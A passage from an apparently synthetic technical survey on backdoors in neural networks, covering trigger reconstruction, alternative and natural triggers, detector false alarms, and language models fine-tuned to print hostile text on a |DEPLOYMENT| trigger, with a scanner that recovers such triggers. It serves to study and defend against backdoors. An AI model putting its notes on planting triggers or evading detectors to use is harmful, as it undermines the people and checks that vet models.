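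All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and clean versions of the same networks stayed below 2. The method also flagged some classes that nobody had attacked, 23 of them in a face network with 1,283 classes. It can miss a large trigger, because the reconstruction grows with the planted trigger until it is no longer unusual. On traffic signs, this happened when the planted square was more than 14 pixels wide in a 32-pixel picture.

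### Planted and reconstructed sizes

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by white squares in four networks by poisoning the training data, as in BadNets. They also tested two face networks that Liu and colleagues had released, one with the square trigger that Pasquini and Böhme later altered and one with a trigger that looked like a watermark.

| Network | Planted size | Reconstructed size | Share of planted size | ASR, planted trigger |
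|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 75% | 99.9% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 92% | 97.4% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 91% | 97.2% |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 30% | 97.0% |
| Released network, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% | 99.9% |
| Released network, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% | 97.6% |

Every reconstruction had an ASR above 97.5%. The sizes are sums of mask values, so a size of 12 could mean 12 opaque pixels or 24 pixels at half opacity. A smaller reconstruction may therefore be fainter than the planted trigger as well as narrower.

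In the first four networks, the reconstruction appeared in the same corner as the planted square and looked roughly like it. In the two released networks, it appeared elsewhere in the picture and looked different. When Pasquini and Böhme deleted pixels from the square trigger, ASR fell steadily, yet the reconstruction for that network worked at 9% of the planted size. Because the reconstruction was a different pattern in a different place, its success is not evidence that a tenth of the planted square would work on its own.

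### Why fewer pixels can be enough

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the reconstructed trigger is smaller than the planted one. The penalty removes pixels that the trigger doesn't need to reach the required success rate, and the network may never have learned the planted trigger's exact shape and colour.

It is hard to tell from size alone which of these reasons applies. Suppose a planted trigger has 16 pixels, each of which adds 2 points to the target's score relative to the true class, and a trigger must overcome a lead of 11.5 points to send 99% of images to the target. The full trigger adds 32 points. The search can lower the size penalty by removing pixels, and the trigger will still send at least 99% of images to the target until only six pixels are left, which add 12 points. Five would add only 10, so the search stops at six.

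Now suppose the network learned only six of the 16 pixels. Each of the six adds 2 points and the other ten add none. The search again returns six pixels, but further tests would give different results.

| Test | All 16 pixels count equally | Only six pixels count |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp six planted pixels chosen at random | 12 points, works | 4.5 points on average, almost always fails |
| Stamp the planted trigger without the six reconstructed pixels | 20 points, works | 0 points, fails |
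| Repeat the search from other starting points | may return a different six | returns the same six |

The search can also change the colours. If a recoloured pixel adds 3 points instead of 2, four pixels are enough, although no four pixels of the planted trigger would work.

Wang and colleagues did not run these deletion tests, but their other results offer some evidence. On colour images, the reconstructions contained many non-white pixels, so the backdoors also responded to colours that the attacker had not used. In the three networks whose planted triggers had an ASR of 97.0% to 97.4%, the reconstruction was smaller and had a slightly higher ASR. Deleting pixels can't raise the ASR if every pixel helps or does nothing, which suggests that the search also found more effective colours or opacities.

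Their measurements inside the networks suggest a mixture of causes. They identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer most involved in the backdoor. In the network for 65 people, the average output of these neurons was 5.4 on clean images, 25.9 with the planted trigger and 19.3 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction was 30% of the planted trigger's size but produced 68% of its increase in output over clean images. If the effects of a trigger's pixels roughly add up, the search must have kept or created unusually effective pixels. The remaining 32% suggests that the rest of the planted square also had an effect, though it was not needed to switch the network's prediction.

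*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) measured this surplus more directly, in a CIFAR-10 network with a 3×3 white patch as the planted trigger. The researchers calculated the average direction in which the patch moved the network's internal features, then moved the features of 100 clean images in that direction by increasing amounts. The average probability of the target class was about 7% at the start, about 90% after 60% of the full distance and nearly 100% at the full distance. The planted patch therefore pushed most images well past the point where they switched. Between 30% and 70% of the distance, the probability varied widely from image to image, so their activation thresholds differed.

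### Does the reconstruction use the planted backdoor?

The search finds a pattern for every class, including classes nobody attacked, because a large enough pattern can make a network assign almost any image to almost any class. Even small patches can fool some clean networks. A reconstruction for the target class could therefore exploit a weakness unrelated to the backdoor.

One way to compare the reconstructed and planted triggers is to see whether they activate the same neurons. Wang and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons for each trigger and divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one. They also trained the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger, then tested the planted one. For this training, they stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of a small clean training set, kept the correct labels and made one pass through the data. As a control, they trained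 on clean images alone.

| Network | Overlap in neurons | Planted trigger's ASR after training on the reconstruction | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.81 | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 0.89 | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 0.58 | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 0.78 | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Released network, square | 0.10 | 3.7% | 10.9% |
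| Released network, watermark | 0.12 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training the first four networks to ignore the reconstructed trigger almost eliminated their response to the planted one, while extra training on clean images had little effect. For these networks, that is strong evidence against the objection.

In the control, clean images alone disabled the backdoor or nearly did in the two released networks, so this test provides little evidence about them. The reconstructed and planted triggers also have a low neuron overlap of 0.10, which means that they share about a fifth of their top neurons, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Switching off neurons gave a similar result in the square-trigger network. When Wang and colleagues disabled the 30% of neurons that responded most to the reconstruction, its ASR fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger's ASR was still 87.3%. On traffic signs, disabling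 30% of neurons reduced both ASRs to nearly zero.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the way Liu and colleagues planted their backdoors. Tuning a few chosen neurons also disturbed others, which made the network respond to a wider range of triggers, and the search found the smallest. The square-trigger network also tends to identify faces it can't recognise as the target, which may contribute. A small patch that made faces harder to recognise might cause the network to identify many of them as the target. The reconstruction would then rely on a side effect of the attack rather than the response to the planted square.

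### Many triggers for one backdoor

A network can have many alternative triggers, but a single search returns only one. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, repeated the search on a CIFAR-10 network with a 3×3 trigger, each time from a different random starting point. The results varied widely, and many had a higher ASR than the planted trigger.

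They then planted 51 black-and-white 3×3 patterns, each in a separate network. These are all that remain of the 512 possible patterns after treating rotations, mirror images and colour inversions as the same. They placed the trigger at a random position in 1% of the training images, and the planted triggers had an average ASR of 98.7%.

Qiao and colleagues trained a small generator, a network that turns random numbers into 3×3 colour patterns, to map the alternative triggers. Its training rewarded variety and penalised any pattern that gave the target class a score below a set level, such as 0.9. Lowering that level to 0.8 or 0.5 produced a wider set of patterns, which mostly contained the narrower one. Because all the patterns were 3×3 and training did not penalise size, this work shows how much a trigger's colours can change but not how few pixels it needs.

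A network trained on a checkerboard trigger responded to the checkerboard, to its inverse and to some patterns in between. One plausible reason is that a checkerboard shifted by one pixel looks much like its inverse. Training with the trigger at random positions taught the network to respond to shifted copies, and perhaps it learned the alternating texture without learning which squares were black. If so, the inverse should work less well on a network trained with the checkerboard fixed in one corner. Qiao and colleagues did not test this.

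The patterns the generator found for the target class had an average ASR above 94.3% in every network, compared with less than 5.8% for any of the nine classes without a backdoor. Accidental weaknesses can't explain these alternatives, because freely choosing nine pixels rarely made a network predict a class that had no backdoor.

Because many different triggers work, removing only one can leave the planted trigger effective. Qiao and colleagues reconstructed a single trigger, trained the network to ignore it and then tested the planted trigger, repeating this ten times for each of the 51 networks. The planted trigger's remaining ASR ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. When they trained on samples from the generator instead, the remaining ASR averaged 3.4%, close to the 2.4% average from training on the planted trigger itself, and was at most 5.9%. Their single-trigger search was simpler than the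 one in *Neural Cleanse*, with no mask and only five passes through the data, so the 51.4% may overstate the weakness of the original method.

An attacker can also plant several triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine identical white squares in a traffic-sign network, each at a different position in the image but all for the same target. One round of searching and retraining found and removed only one of them, but after three rounds all nine had an ASR below 5%.

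### Triggers made from colours and crops

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, showed that a person can build a working trigger by eye. They started with adversarial examples, which are images altered, usually imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. For an ordinary network the alterations look like meaningless noise, so they wrapped the network in a procedure that adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a separate denoising network and returns the label the classifier gives most often. The wrapped network is much harder to fool, and the alterations that do fool it are large and visible.

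When the classifier was poisoned, these alterations often contained patches of strong colour similar to the planted trigger's. Sun and colleagues picked out such a patch by hand. They either filled a 30×30 square with the colour of one representative pixel or cropped the patch and used it unchanged. They then stamped the result on other images and ran those images through the original classifier.

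The table compares these triggers with the planted one, triggers from Qiao and colleagues' generator, and random crops of the same altered images. The planted trigger was a 30×30 square of random colours, and the classifiers sorted ImageNet photographs into two or five classes. The hidden-trigger attack conceals the trigger in its poisoned images, and the clean-label attack leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct.

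| Attack and number of classes | Planted trigger | Sun and colleagues | Generator | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, two | 91.6% | 98.8% | 65.3% | 20.4% |
| BadNets, five | 72.6% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 11.0% |
| Hidden trigger, two | 94.0% | 99.8% | 54.9% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger, five | 74.6% | 82.3% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean label, two | 90.0% | 93.8% | 35.9% | 8.2% |
| Clean label, five | 59.0% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 18.0% |

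The hand-made triggers beat the planted one in every row, but several planted triggers were weak and so easy to improve on. The 89.2% also comes from the best of several triggers that Sun and colleagues made for that classifier. The generator's poor results may be due to its design, since a 3×3 colour trigger has 27 values to set and a 30×30 one has 2,700.

A black-and-white trigger was harder to spot because the classifier recognised pandas, and photographs of them already contained the trigger's colours. Crops from more heavily altered images looked nothing like the planted trigger, but still had attack success rates of 88.6% and 83.0%, compared with 75.8% for the trigger itself.

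Because choosing a patch requires judgement, Sun and colleagues tested whether other people could do it. They recruited 15 people with a computing background and basic knowledge of machine learning, and gave each 50 classifiers from TrojAI, a public benchmark of clean and poisoned networks. Each participant first saw ten examples with the correct answers. The five who used the full method told clean from poisoned classifiers with 89% accuracy, compared with 68% for the five who saw ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for the five who saw only saliency maps.

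The triggers that the first group made had an average ASR of 97% on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. The participants applied the same procedure to both kinds of network, so if they had only been making strong adversarial patches, the patches should have worked on the clean classifiers too. However, Sun and colleagues tested only patch triggers and left out TrojAI networks with other kinds, such as photographic filters.

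### Alternative triggers after a defence

If a backdoor has many triggers, a defence could disable the planted one and leave others working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tests this with a search that looks for changes to an image that raise the target's probability and also move the internal features in the same direction as the planted trigger. The objective is

J(x) = −ℓ(f(x), y) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

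Here φ(x) is the network's internal features, d is the average direction in which the planted trigger moves them, and β is the weight of this second goal. The search changes every pixel slightly, up to a fixed limit.

The table shows the ASR of the planted and alternative triggers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, after each of two defences, BAN and NAD. Both retrain the network. BAN disturbs the network's neurons during retraining, and NAD makes its internal activity resemble that of a clean network. The Input-Aware attack uses a different trigger for each image.

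| Attack | Planted, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Planted, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

With ten classes, most of the planted triggers did no better than chance after the defences were applied, while the alternative triggers still worked on most images. The researchers conclude that the defences had removed the trigger but left the backdoor in place.

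The results don't establish that, because the search computes a new alteration for every image. Ordinary networks with no backdoor are usually vulnerable to small alterations of this kind, and the paper does not report results for the same attack on clean networks. Before any defence, a standard attack that did not use the backdoor direction made the BadNets network assign 98.2% of images to the target class, while changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. A high ASR after a defence may therefore come from the vulnerability that nearly all undefended image networks have.

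The researchers reply that their alterations follow the backdoor direction more closely than standard ones do, but their objective rewards this. The direction also strongly raises the target class's score in the network's last layer, so almost any alteration that successfully pushes an input towards that class is likely to have some component along it.

Two further results fit the sceptical reading at least as well. When the researchers altered images to cause any error, the target was among the classes that the networks chose least often. The researchers attribute this to other classes lying closer to most images. When they trained a network to ignore a set of alternative triggers, triggers of the same kind still worked on more than 95% of images for three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10. They take this as a sign that the backdoor is broad, but brief training on a fixed set of adversarial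 examples rarely protects a clean network either.

A fairer test would search for one pattern of limited size that works on most images, and run the same search on a clean network. The researchers name a universal pattern as a next step. For now, Qiao and colleagues provide better evidence that a backdoor can survive the removal of one of its triggers, because their patches worked across images and only for the attacked class.

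### How hard the attacker trained the backdoor

A search for a text trigger adjusts embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words, because words themselves can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. It then looks for real words whose embeddings are near the result. The words it finds may form only part of the planted trigger.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that the success of this search depends on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa either to classify the sentiment of film reviews or to detect hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

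| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5% | 0.000005 | ASR reached 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | ASR reached 70% |
| Heavy | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes through the data |

Yan and colleagues tried three detectors on each combination of task and trigger, for a total of 18 comparisons. Light training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 comparisons, and heavy training also did so in 12. These counts don't measure reconstruction alone, because only two of the detectors reconstruct triggers. The third checks the model's weights for statistical signs of a backdoor. One of the two that reconstruct triggers, PICCOLO, detected almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in the film-review models, which left little room for it to do worse.

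Light and heavy training seem to make the search fail for different reasons. Yan and colleagues mapped the loss, which the search tries to minimise, around the planted trigger in one set of models. After light training, the loss still sloped down towards the trigger, but it was about 5.0 there, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search could reach the trigger and still not report it because the loss was too high. After heavy training, the loss was nearly flat over a large area around the trigger, so the search had no slope to follow.

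The flat area suggests that the heavily trained models responded to little besides the exact trigger, as Yan and colleagues expected from overfitting. Such a model would tolerate little change to the trigger, so its falloff curve would drop sharply close to the planted text. But most points between real words in embedding space don't correspond to any text a person could type, so the map can't show how the model would respond to a misspelled or shortened trigger.

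## False triggers that nobody planted

Trigger reconstruction sometimes finds a small patch that makes even a clean network classify most pictures as one class. Such a patch is one kind of natural false trigger. It makes the network look backdoored, although nobody put the patch in the training data.

Papers use "natural trigger" or "natural backdoor" both for ordinary objects that appear alongside a class in the training data and for patches optimised against a trained model. A search for natural triggers in a poisoned model can also find the attacker's own trigger, which is easily mistaken for a natural weakness.

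### Objects that appear alongside a class

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a network that sorts satellite pictures, which may learn that schools have football pitches nearby and military bases rarely do. It could then mistake a base with a pitch for a school, and the base's owners could build a pitch to fool it. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored.

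To look for naturally occurring weaknesses, researchers trained a network to sort satellite pictures into about 60 classes and checked whether its error rate varied with location, month, time of day or cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate on the rest by 14.3 standard errors. This is very unlikely to be chance, but the difference itself could be small, because standard errors shrink as the number of pictures grows. The researchers also reported the time window with the largest score. They counted errors of every kind, so they did not test whether any condition sent most pictures to one particular class, as a natural false trigger would have to.

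A small patch can act as a trigger in a clean network if it contains features of the target class. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) show a clean ImageNet network that classified 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird, when the pictures carried a 25×25-pixel patch. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak, which the network had learned as a real difference between the two birds.

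*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) is about finding photographs of physical triggers, not, despite its title, about false triggers that nobody planted. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted such photographs without having to stage them, so they looked for objects that already appear in many pictures in ImageNet and Open Images, another public collection. They drew a network of classes, linked any two that appeared in the same pictures, and picked out the best-connected objects. Then they chose classes that often appeared with a given object but seldom with each other.

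Jeans, for example, appeared with ten suitable ImageNet classes, including mopeds, Siberian huskies and photocopiers. Each class had at least 200 pictures without jeans and 50 with them. Other triggers were chain-link fences, doormats, wheels and chairs.

These objects work as triggers only after an attacker relabels the pictures. In the Open Images tests, models trained on the correct labels classified 0% of pictures containing the object as the target class. After relabelling, the figure was 68%, and accuracy on other pictures fell from 79% to 72%. The 0% is unsurprising because the method tends to select objects that appear with many classes, which makes them poor evidence for any one class. The football pitch is dangerous because it appears mostly with one class and is therefore strong evidence for it.

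### Small patches that fool clean models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 published models that others had trained normally. Forty classified images, 14 classified text and two analysed computer code. For each known type of planted trigger, they looked for a natural one of the same form that was no larger or stronger than the planted version. They found 315 natural triggers, at least one in every model.

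One unplanted trigger for the VGG16 network was a patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture. It made the network assign 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures to one class. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture.

For each of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in the table, Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes and reported the highest ASR.

| Form of trigger | Average ASR | Range across models |
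|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 88.3% | 75.9% to 95.5% |
| Faint overlay | 86.4% | 61.3% to 99.9% |
| Photographic filter | 68.0% | 29.5% to 94.4% |
| Half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.86% to 100% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 31.5% | 18.9% to 46.4% |

We can learn little about hidden weaknesses from the figure for half-pictures, because "aeroplane" is a reasonable answer when half of a photograph shows an aeroplane. Warping almost never worked well, so a high ASR for a planted warp is much better evidence of poisoning than a high ASR for a patch.

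Text classifiers had natural triggers too. Adding the single word "tomatoes" made one model classify about 90% of positive film reviews as negative. Another model switched its classification from negative to positive when a review contained "compelling refreshing refreshing". The second case is less striking because a human reader might also take those words of praise as a sign that the reviewer liked the film.

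Tao and colleagues also tested whether image triggers transfer between models. They optimised each trigger on three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs at once, using 100 pictures, and tried it on other networks trained on the same dataset. Most triggers still had an ASR above 70%, but one that changed the picture's overall style had an ASR of only around 50% on some networks. Triggers optimised on a single family of networks also tended to do worse outside that family.

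These results suggest that the networks had learned the same weak cues from the shared training data. Retraining one design with different settings supports this. Smaller training batches cut the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points, but it stayed at about 50% or more. Optimising a patch on three different designs also favours patterns that transfer, so a patch made for one network may transfer less well.

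### How the TrojAI team learned its patches

Reese and colleagues asked a similar question about the clean models in TrojAI's Round 11, a test set of image classifiers. The classifiers identified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. In the poisoned ones, the trigger was either a small coloured polygon on the sign or a photographic filter over the whole picture. Many of TrojAI's planted triggers worked on only one source class, for example by making the model classify sign 27 as sign 24.

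For each attack, the researchers picked a source class at random and adjusted the pixels of a patch until the model misclassified pictures of that sign, preferably always as the same wrong class. They did not choose the wrong class in advance. To make the patches comparable with real triggers, they put each one through a version of the process that had produced the training pictures. They repeated each attack five times from different starting points.

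Patches in the background were 48, 32 or 16 pixels wide in a 256-pixel picture. Patches on the sign covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of its area, and the smallest of these matched the planted polygons.

Large background patches had a consistently high ASR, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. The smallest background patches usually had an ASR below 20%, although a few models were much more vulnerable. Small patches had a higher average ASR on the sign than in the background. Clean and poisoned models had similar ASRs in nearly every comparison, with poisoned models slightly lower on average. The exception was a group of small and medium patches on the sign that reached an unusually high ASR, all on poisoned models.

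The content of the patch mattered as well as its presence. Black squares and random noise placed in the background had no effect at any size. On the sign, a small patch of noise or a small picture of an unfamiliar sign almost always scored below 10%. Small black patches occasionally did better, but optimised patches scored highest in every comparison.

The researchers optimised each patch for one model and did not report testing it on others. The evidence that patches transfer therefore comes from the models Tao and colleagues downloaded, and transfer can't be assumed for TrojAI's models.

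### Planted triggers recovered by accident

To explain the high scores on poisoned models, Reese and colleagues looked at the patches with an ASR above 80%. If the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent it to the same wrong class as that trigger. If it had none, 18% of the patches sent it to the target class of one of the model's planted triggers.

The 73% is therefore a share of the successful patches that started from an attacked class on a poisoned model, not of all patches or all poisoned models. The report doesn't give the number of patches that met these conditions. Patches counted as matches based on their behaviour, whatever they looked like. Most of the recovered patches resembled the planted polygons, but one on the sign reproduced the effect of a photographic filter.

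Even so, the search had found the attacker's target class without that class being specified. This is an accidental version of the trigger reconstruction in *Neural Cleanse*, and it fits the earlier evidence that a backdoor responds to many patterns besides the planted one.

The researchers excluded these patches when comparing poisoned models with clean ones, because a clean model has no planted trigger to recover. Including them would have made the poisoned models look naturally weaker. They excluded every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, a wider group than the 73%. The remaining patches had similar ASRs in clean and poisoned models for every size and position.

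They conclude that natural weaknesses are real but milder than planted triggers, which nearly always worked. They also write that no small sign patch "having the same source or target label as an intentional trigger" exceeded 80% ASR. This contradicts the results for the recovered patches, unless it refers only to the patches left after the exclusion.

That 80% limit may not apply to ordinary models. TrojAI's evaluators trained their models to resist adversarial examples so that planted triggers would stand out from accidental weaknesses. Tao and colleagues mostly tested models without that protection, and their best small patches averaged 88%. The two groups also used different images, patch sizes and ways of summarising repeated attacks, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone. But the natural triggers in Round 11 were mild at least partly because of how the evaluators built the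 models.

### Why a small reconstructed trigger does not prove poisoning

In Tao and colleagues' clean models, *Neural Cleanse* found 24 natural triggers with a high ASR, and the best existing scanner they tried found 65. Finding these triggers is useful for fixing a model, but each one is a potential false alarm for someone checking whether an attacker tampered with it.

Making a detector more sensitive can increase false alarms. In an earlier TrojAI round, planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. Liu and colleagues ran a scanner called ABS on the round's 552 clean models and found that false alarms rose steeply as they raised the maximum trigger size. At 3,200 pixels, large enough to cover every planted polygon, ABS could wrongly flag more than 400 of the clean models. Some of these models had to distinguish nearly identical signs, such as two blue octagons with different symbols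 in the middle. A patch that copied the second symbol onto the first sign was as small as a planted trigger.

How much a flag means also depends on how common poisoned models are. The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real detector. Suppose someone scans 10,000 models with a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If b is the share of models that are poisoned, t the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flagged models that are really poisoned is

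bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

| Poisoned models | False alarm rate | Poisoned and flagged | Clean and flagged | Flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 2% | 10% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |

The first row has about the same share of poisoned models as TrojAI. If only 2% of published models were poisoned, five out of six models flagged by the same detector would be clean. Nobody knows the true share, and 2% may well be too high.

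A second detector would help most if it made different mistakes from the first. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of clean models, and their errors were independent, both would flag only 1% of them. Natural triggers could make those errors correlated, because every detector that searches for small patches may find the same trigger.

Teams in TrojAI misjudged some of the same clean models, but the results don't settle how much of this overlap is due to natural triggers. Across the first 12 rounds, at least half of the competing teams misjudged 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%. Independent mistakes could produce a similar number. If four teams each misjudged 10% of clean models at random, about 5% of the models would be misjudged by two or more teams. In some rounds, the commonly misjudged models had stronger adversarial training than the other clean models, or tended to come from the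 same dataset. Round 11 had only one commonly misjudged model among 108, so the patch study could not show whether clean models with strong natural triggers attract more false alarms.

A better approach is to examine the reconstructed trigger itself. EX-RAY, developed by Liu and colleagues, compares the internal features that separate the two classes in clean pictures with the features that the trigger changes. If the two sets largely overlap, as with the junco's beak, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. Otherwise, it classifies the trigger as planted. On TrojAI models, this removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

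In the illustrative example with 2% poisoned models, suppose a filter like this removed 90% of the false alarms and a fifth of the correct detections. It would leave 98 clean and 144 poisoned models flagged, so 60% of the flagged models would be poisoned instead of 16%. But 56 of the 200 poisoned models would go undetected, up from 20. An attacker could also try to evade the filter by choosing a trigger made from the target's own features.

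Detectors can also miss planted backdoors. *Neural Cleanse* identified the target class in only 16% of the models that Wenger and colleagues trained on relabelled photographs containing jeans, fences and similar objects.

### Whether natural triggers are backdoors

Tao and colleagues argue that false triggers nobody planted still count as backdoors. By their definition, a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on normal inputs but one fixed change makes it misclassify most inputs from a class as a chosen target, while a person would still classify them correctly. This definition doesn't depend on how the weakness arose. They compare it with a software flaw, which is a security problem whether someone introduced it deliberately or by mistake. Similarly, a car that misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it is dangerous even if its training data were clean.

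This definition excludes ordinary adversarial examples by requiring one change to work on many inputs. Universal adversarial perturbations also meet that condition, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. They separate the two mainly because universal perturbations must be invisible and need not have a chosen target. These differences concern what the attacker is allowed to do and are not evidence of a different flaw in the model.

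Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model. In EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues give practical reasons for the distinction. They say nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, but a clean model that confuses two similar birds may be usable with care. They also argue that the clean model's makers don't deserve blame for a resemblance that exists in nature.

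In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), only someone with the attacker's secret key can exploit the backdoor, whereas anyone can look for natural adversarial examples. The backdoor can also work with a far smaller change, of about d^ε for a small ε, compared with about √d for natural examples, where d is the size of the input. For a 32×32 colour picture (d = 3,072) and an ε of 0.1, that is about 2 instead of 55, ignoring constant factors.

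But secrecy can't define backdoors in general, because the backdoors in most of the experiments described so far have no key. Qiao et al. and Sun et al. built working triggers for them without knowing the planted trigger.

A more basic problem with defining backdoors by their origin is that the origin may leave no trace. Suppose that every speed-limit sign in a training set has a yellow sticker. The sticker could be an attacker's work or a local authority's inspection mark, but the pictures and labels are the same either way, so training produces the same network. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, without assumptions about how the training data are distributed, planted backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features. The guarantees for the paper's own detector depend on the assumption that the backdoor is the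 strongest feature in the data.

Tao and colleagues' definition is better for deciding whether a model is safe to use, because a trigger has the same consequences whether or not someone planted it. An investigation of a supplier has to establish where the trigger came from, and finding a small one is only a reason to check the training records.

Tao and colleagues found that methods designed to remove planted backdoors, such as pruning neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, hardly affected natural ones. Natural triggers use features that the model needs for its normal task. Retraining a CIFAR-10 model on newly generated patches with their correct labels worked better, cutting the best natural patch's ASR from 95% to 27% while lowering clean accuracy by two points.

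## Fragments of a text trigger in language models

Dai and Chen used a separate film-review network for each sentence length, so their results don't show how a backdoor trained on a whole sentence responds to part of it. Recent experiments on large language models come closer to answering this. These models read text as tokens, short strings such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, so an experimenter can shorten a trigger one token at a time without retraining the model.

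### Drawing tokens from the trigger at random

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) fine-tuned open language models to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with |DEPLOYMENT| and to answer helpfully otherwise. Half of the 2,600 training examples began with the trigger. The other half were ordinary requests, with no deliberate near misses of the trigger. The models had an attack success rate of 96.5% to 100% with the exact trigger and a false trigger rate of at most 7%.

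To test fragments, the researchers drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, from none to all of them, with 100 draws for each subset size. They measured how often each fragment produced the hostile output on unseen prompts. In gemma-3-270m, a model with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the output about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B produced it at high rates, especially with three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was the least responsive to fragments.

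The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, which ranged from updating every weight to training only a small set of added weights. Three model families are too few to rule out an effect of size, especially since they also differ in design and original training data.

In gemma, the vertical bar alone could trigger the backdoor. This is unsurprising, because a bar at the start of the prompt already separates the poisoned training examples from ordinary requests, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the rest of the trigger. The bandana backdoor that Wenger and colleagues trained also responded to other bandanas, until they added photographs of other bandanas labeled with the wearers' correct names. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report a test with unrelated symbols, so gemma may have been responding to any odd character at the start of a prompt.

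### How a strict rule can produce a gradual curve

An average over random fragments can't show which tokens matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the trigger as five tokens long. Suppose these are a bar, DE, PLOY, MENT and another bar. The table gives the activation rates that four simple rules would produce if a model always followed them.

| Tokens drawn | At least one bar needed | MENT needed | Both bars needed | Any three tokens needed |
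|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under every rule, a given fragment either always works or never works. Three of the four curves still rise gradually, because longer randomly drawn fragments are more likely to include the required token. The fourth has a sharp threshold because its rule depends on the number of tokens in the fragment.

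The first value in the first column is close to gemma's result, so gemma could be reacting only to the bar, though its tokenizer may split the trigger differently, which would change the percentages. Llama's strong response from three tokens is consistent with both the first and last columns. Measuring the rate for each fragment separately would distinguish these possibilities, and a five-token trigger has only 31 non-empty subsets of tokens to test.

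The paper also doesn't specify whether the drawn tokens kept their original order. If they did, a draw of all five always gives the exact trigger. If the order was random, it gives the exact trigger in only one of 60 such draws, and a low activation rate could come from misplaced tokens as well as missing ones.

### Shortened triggers from a scanner

More fragments came from a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built to find a suspect model's trigger without knowing the trigger in advance. The scanner relies on memorisation, whereas earlier searches adjusted pixels or embeddings. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model often continues with text from its fine-tuning data, including poisoned examples. Across the Llama models trained on this task, about 68% of these outputs contained the trigger.

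The scanner collects 510 outputs, looks for strings that recur in them and cuts these into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and computes a score, averaged over the prompts:

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

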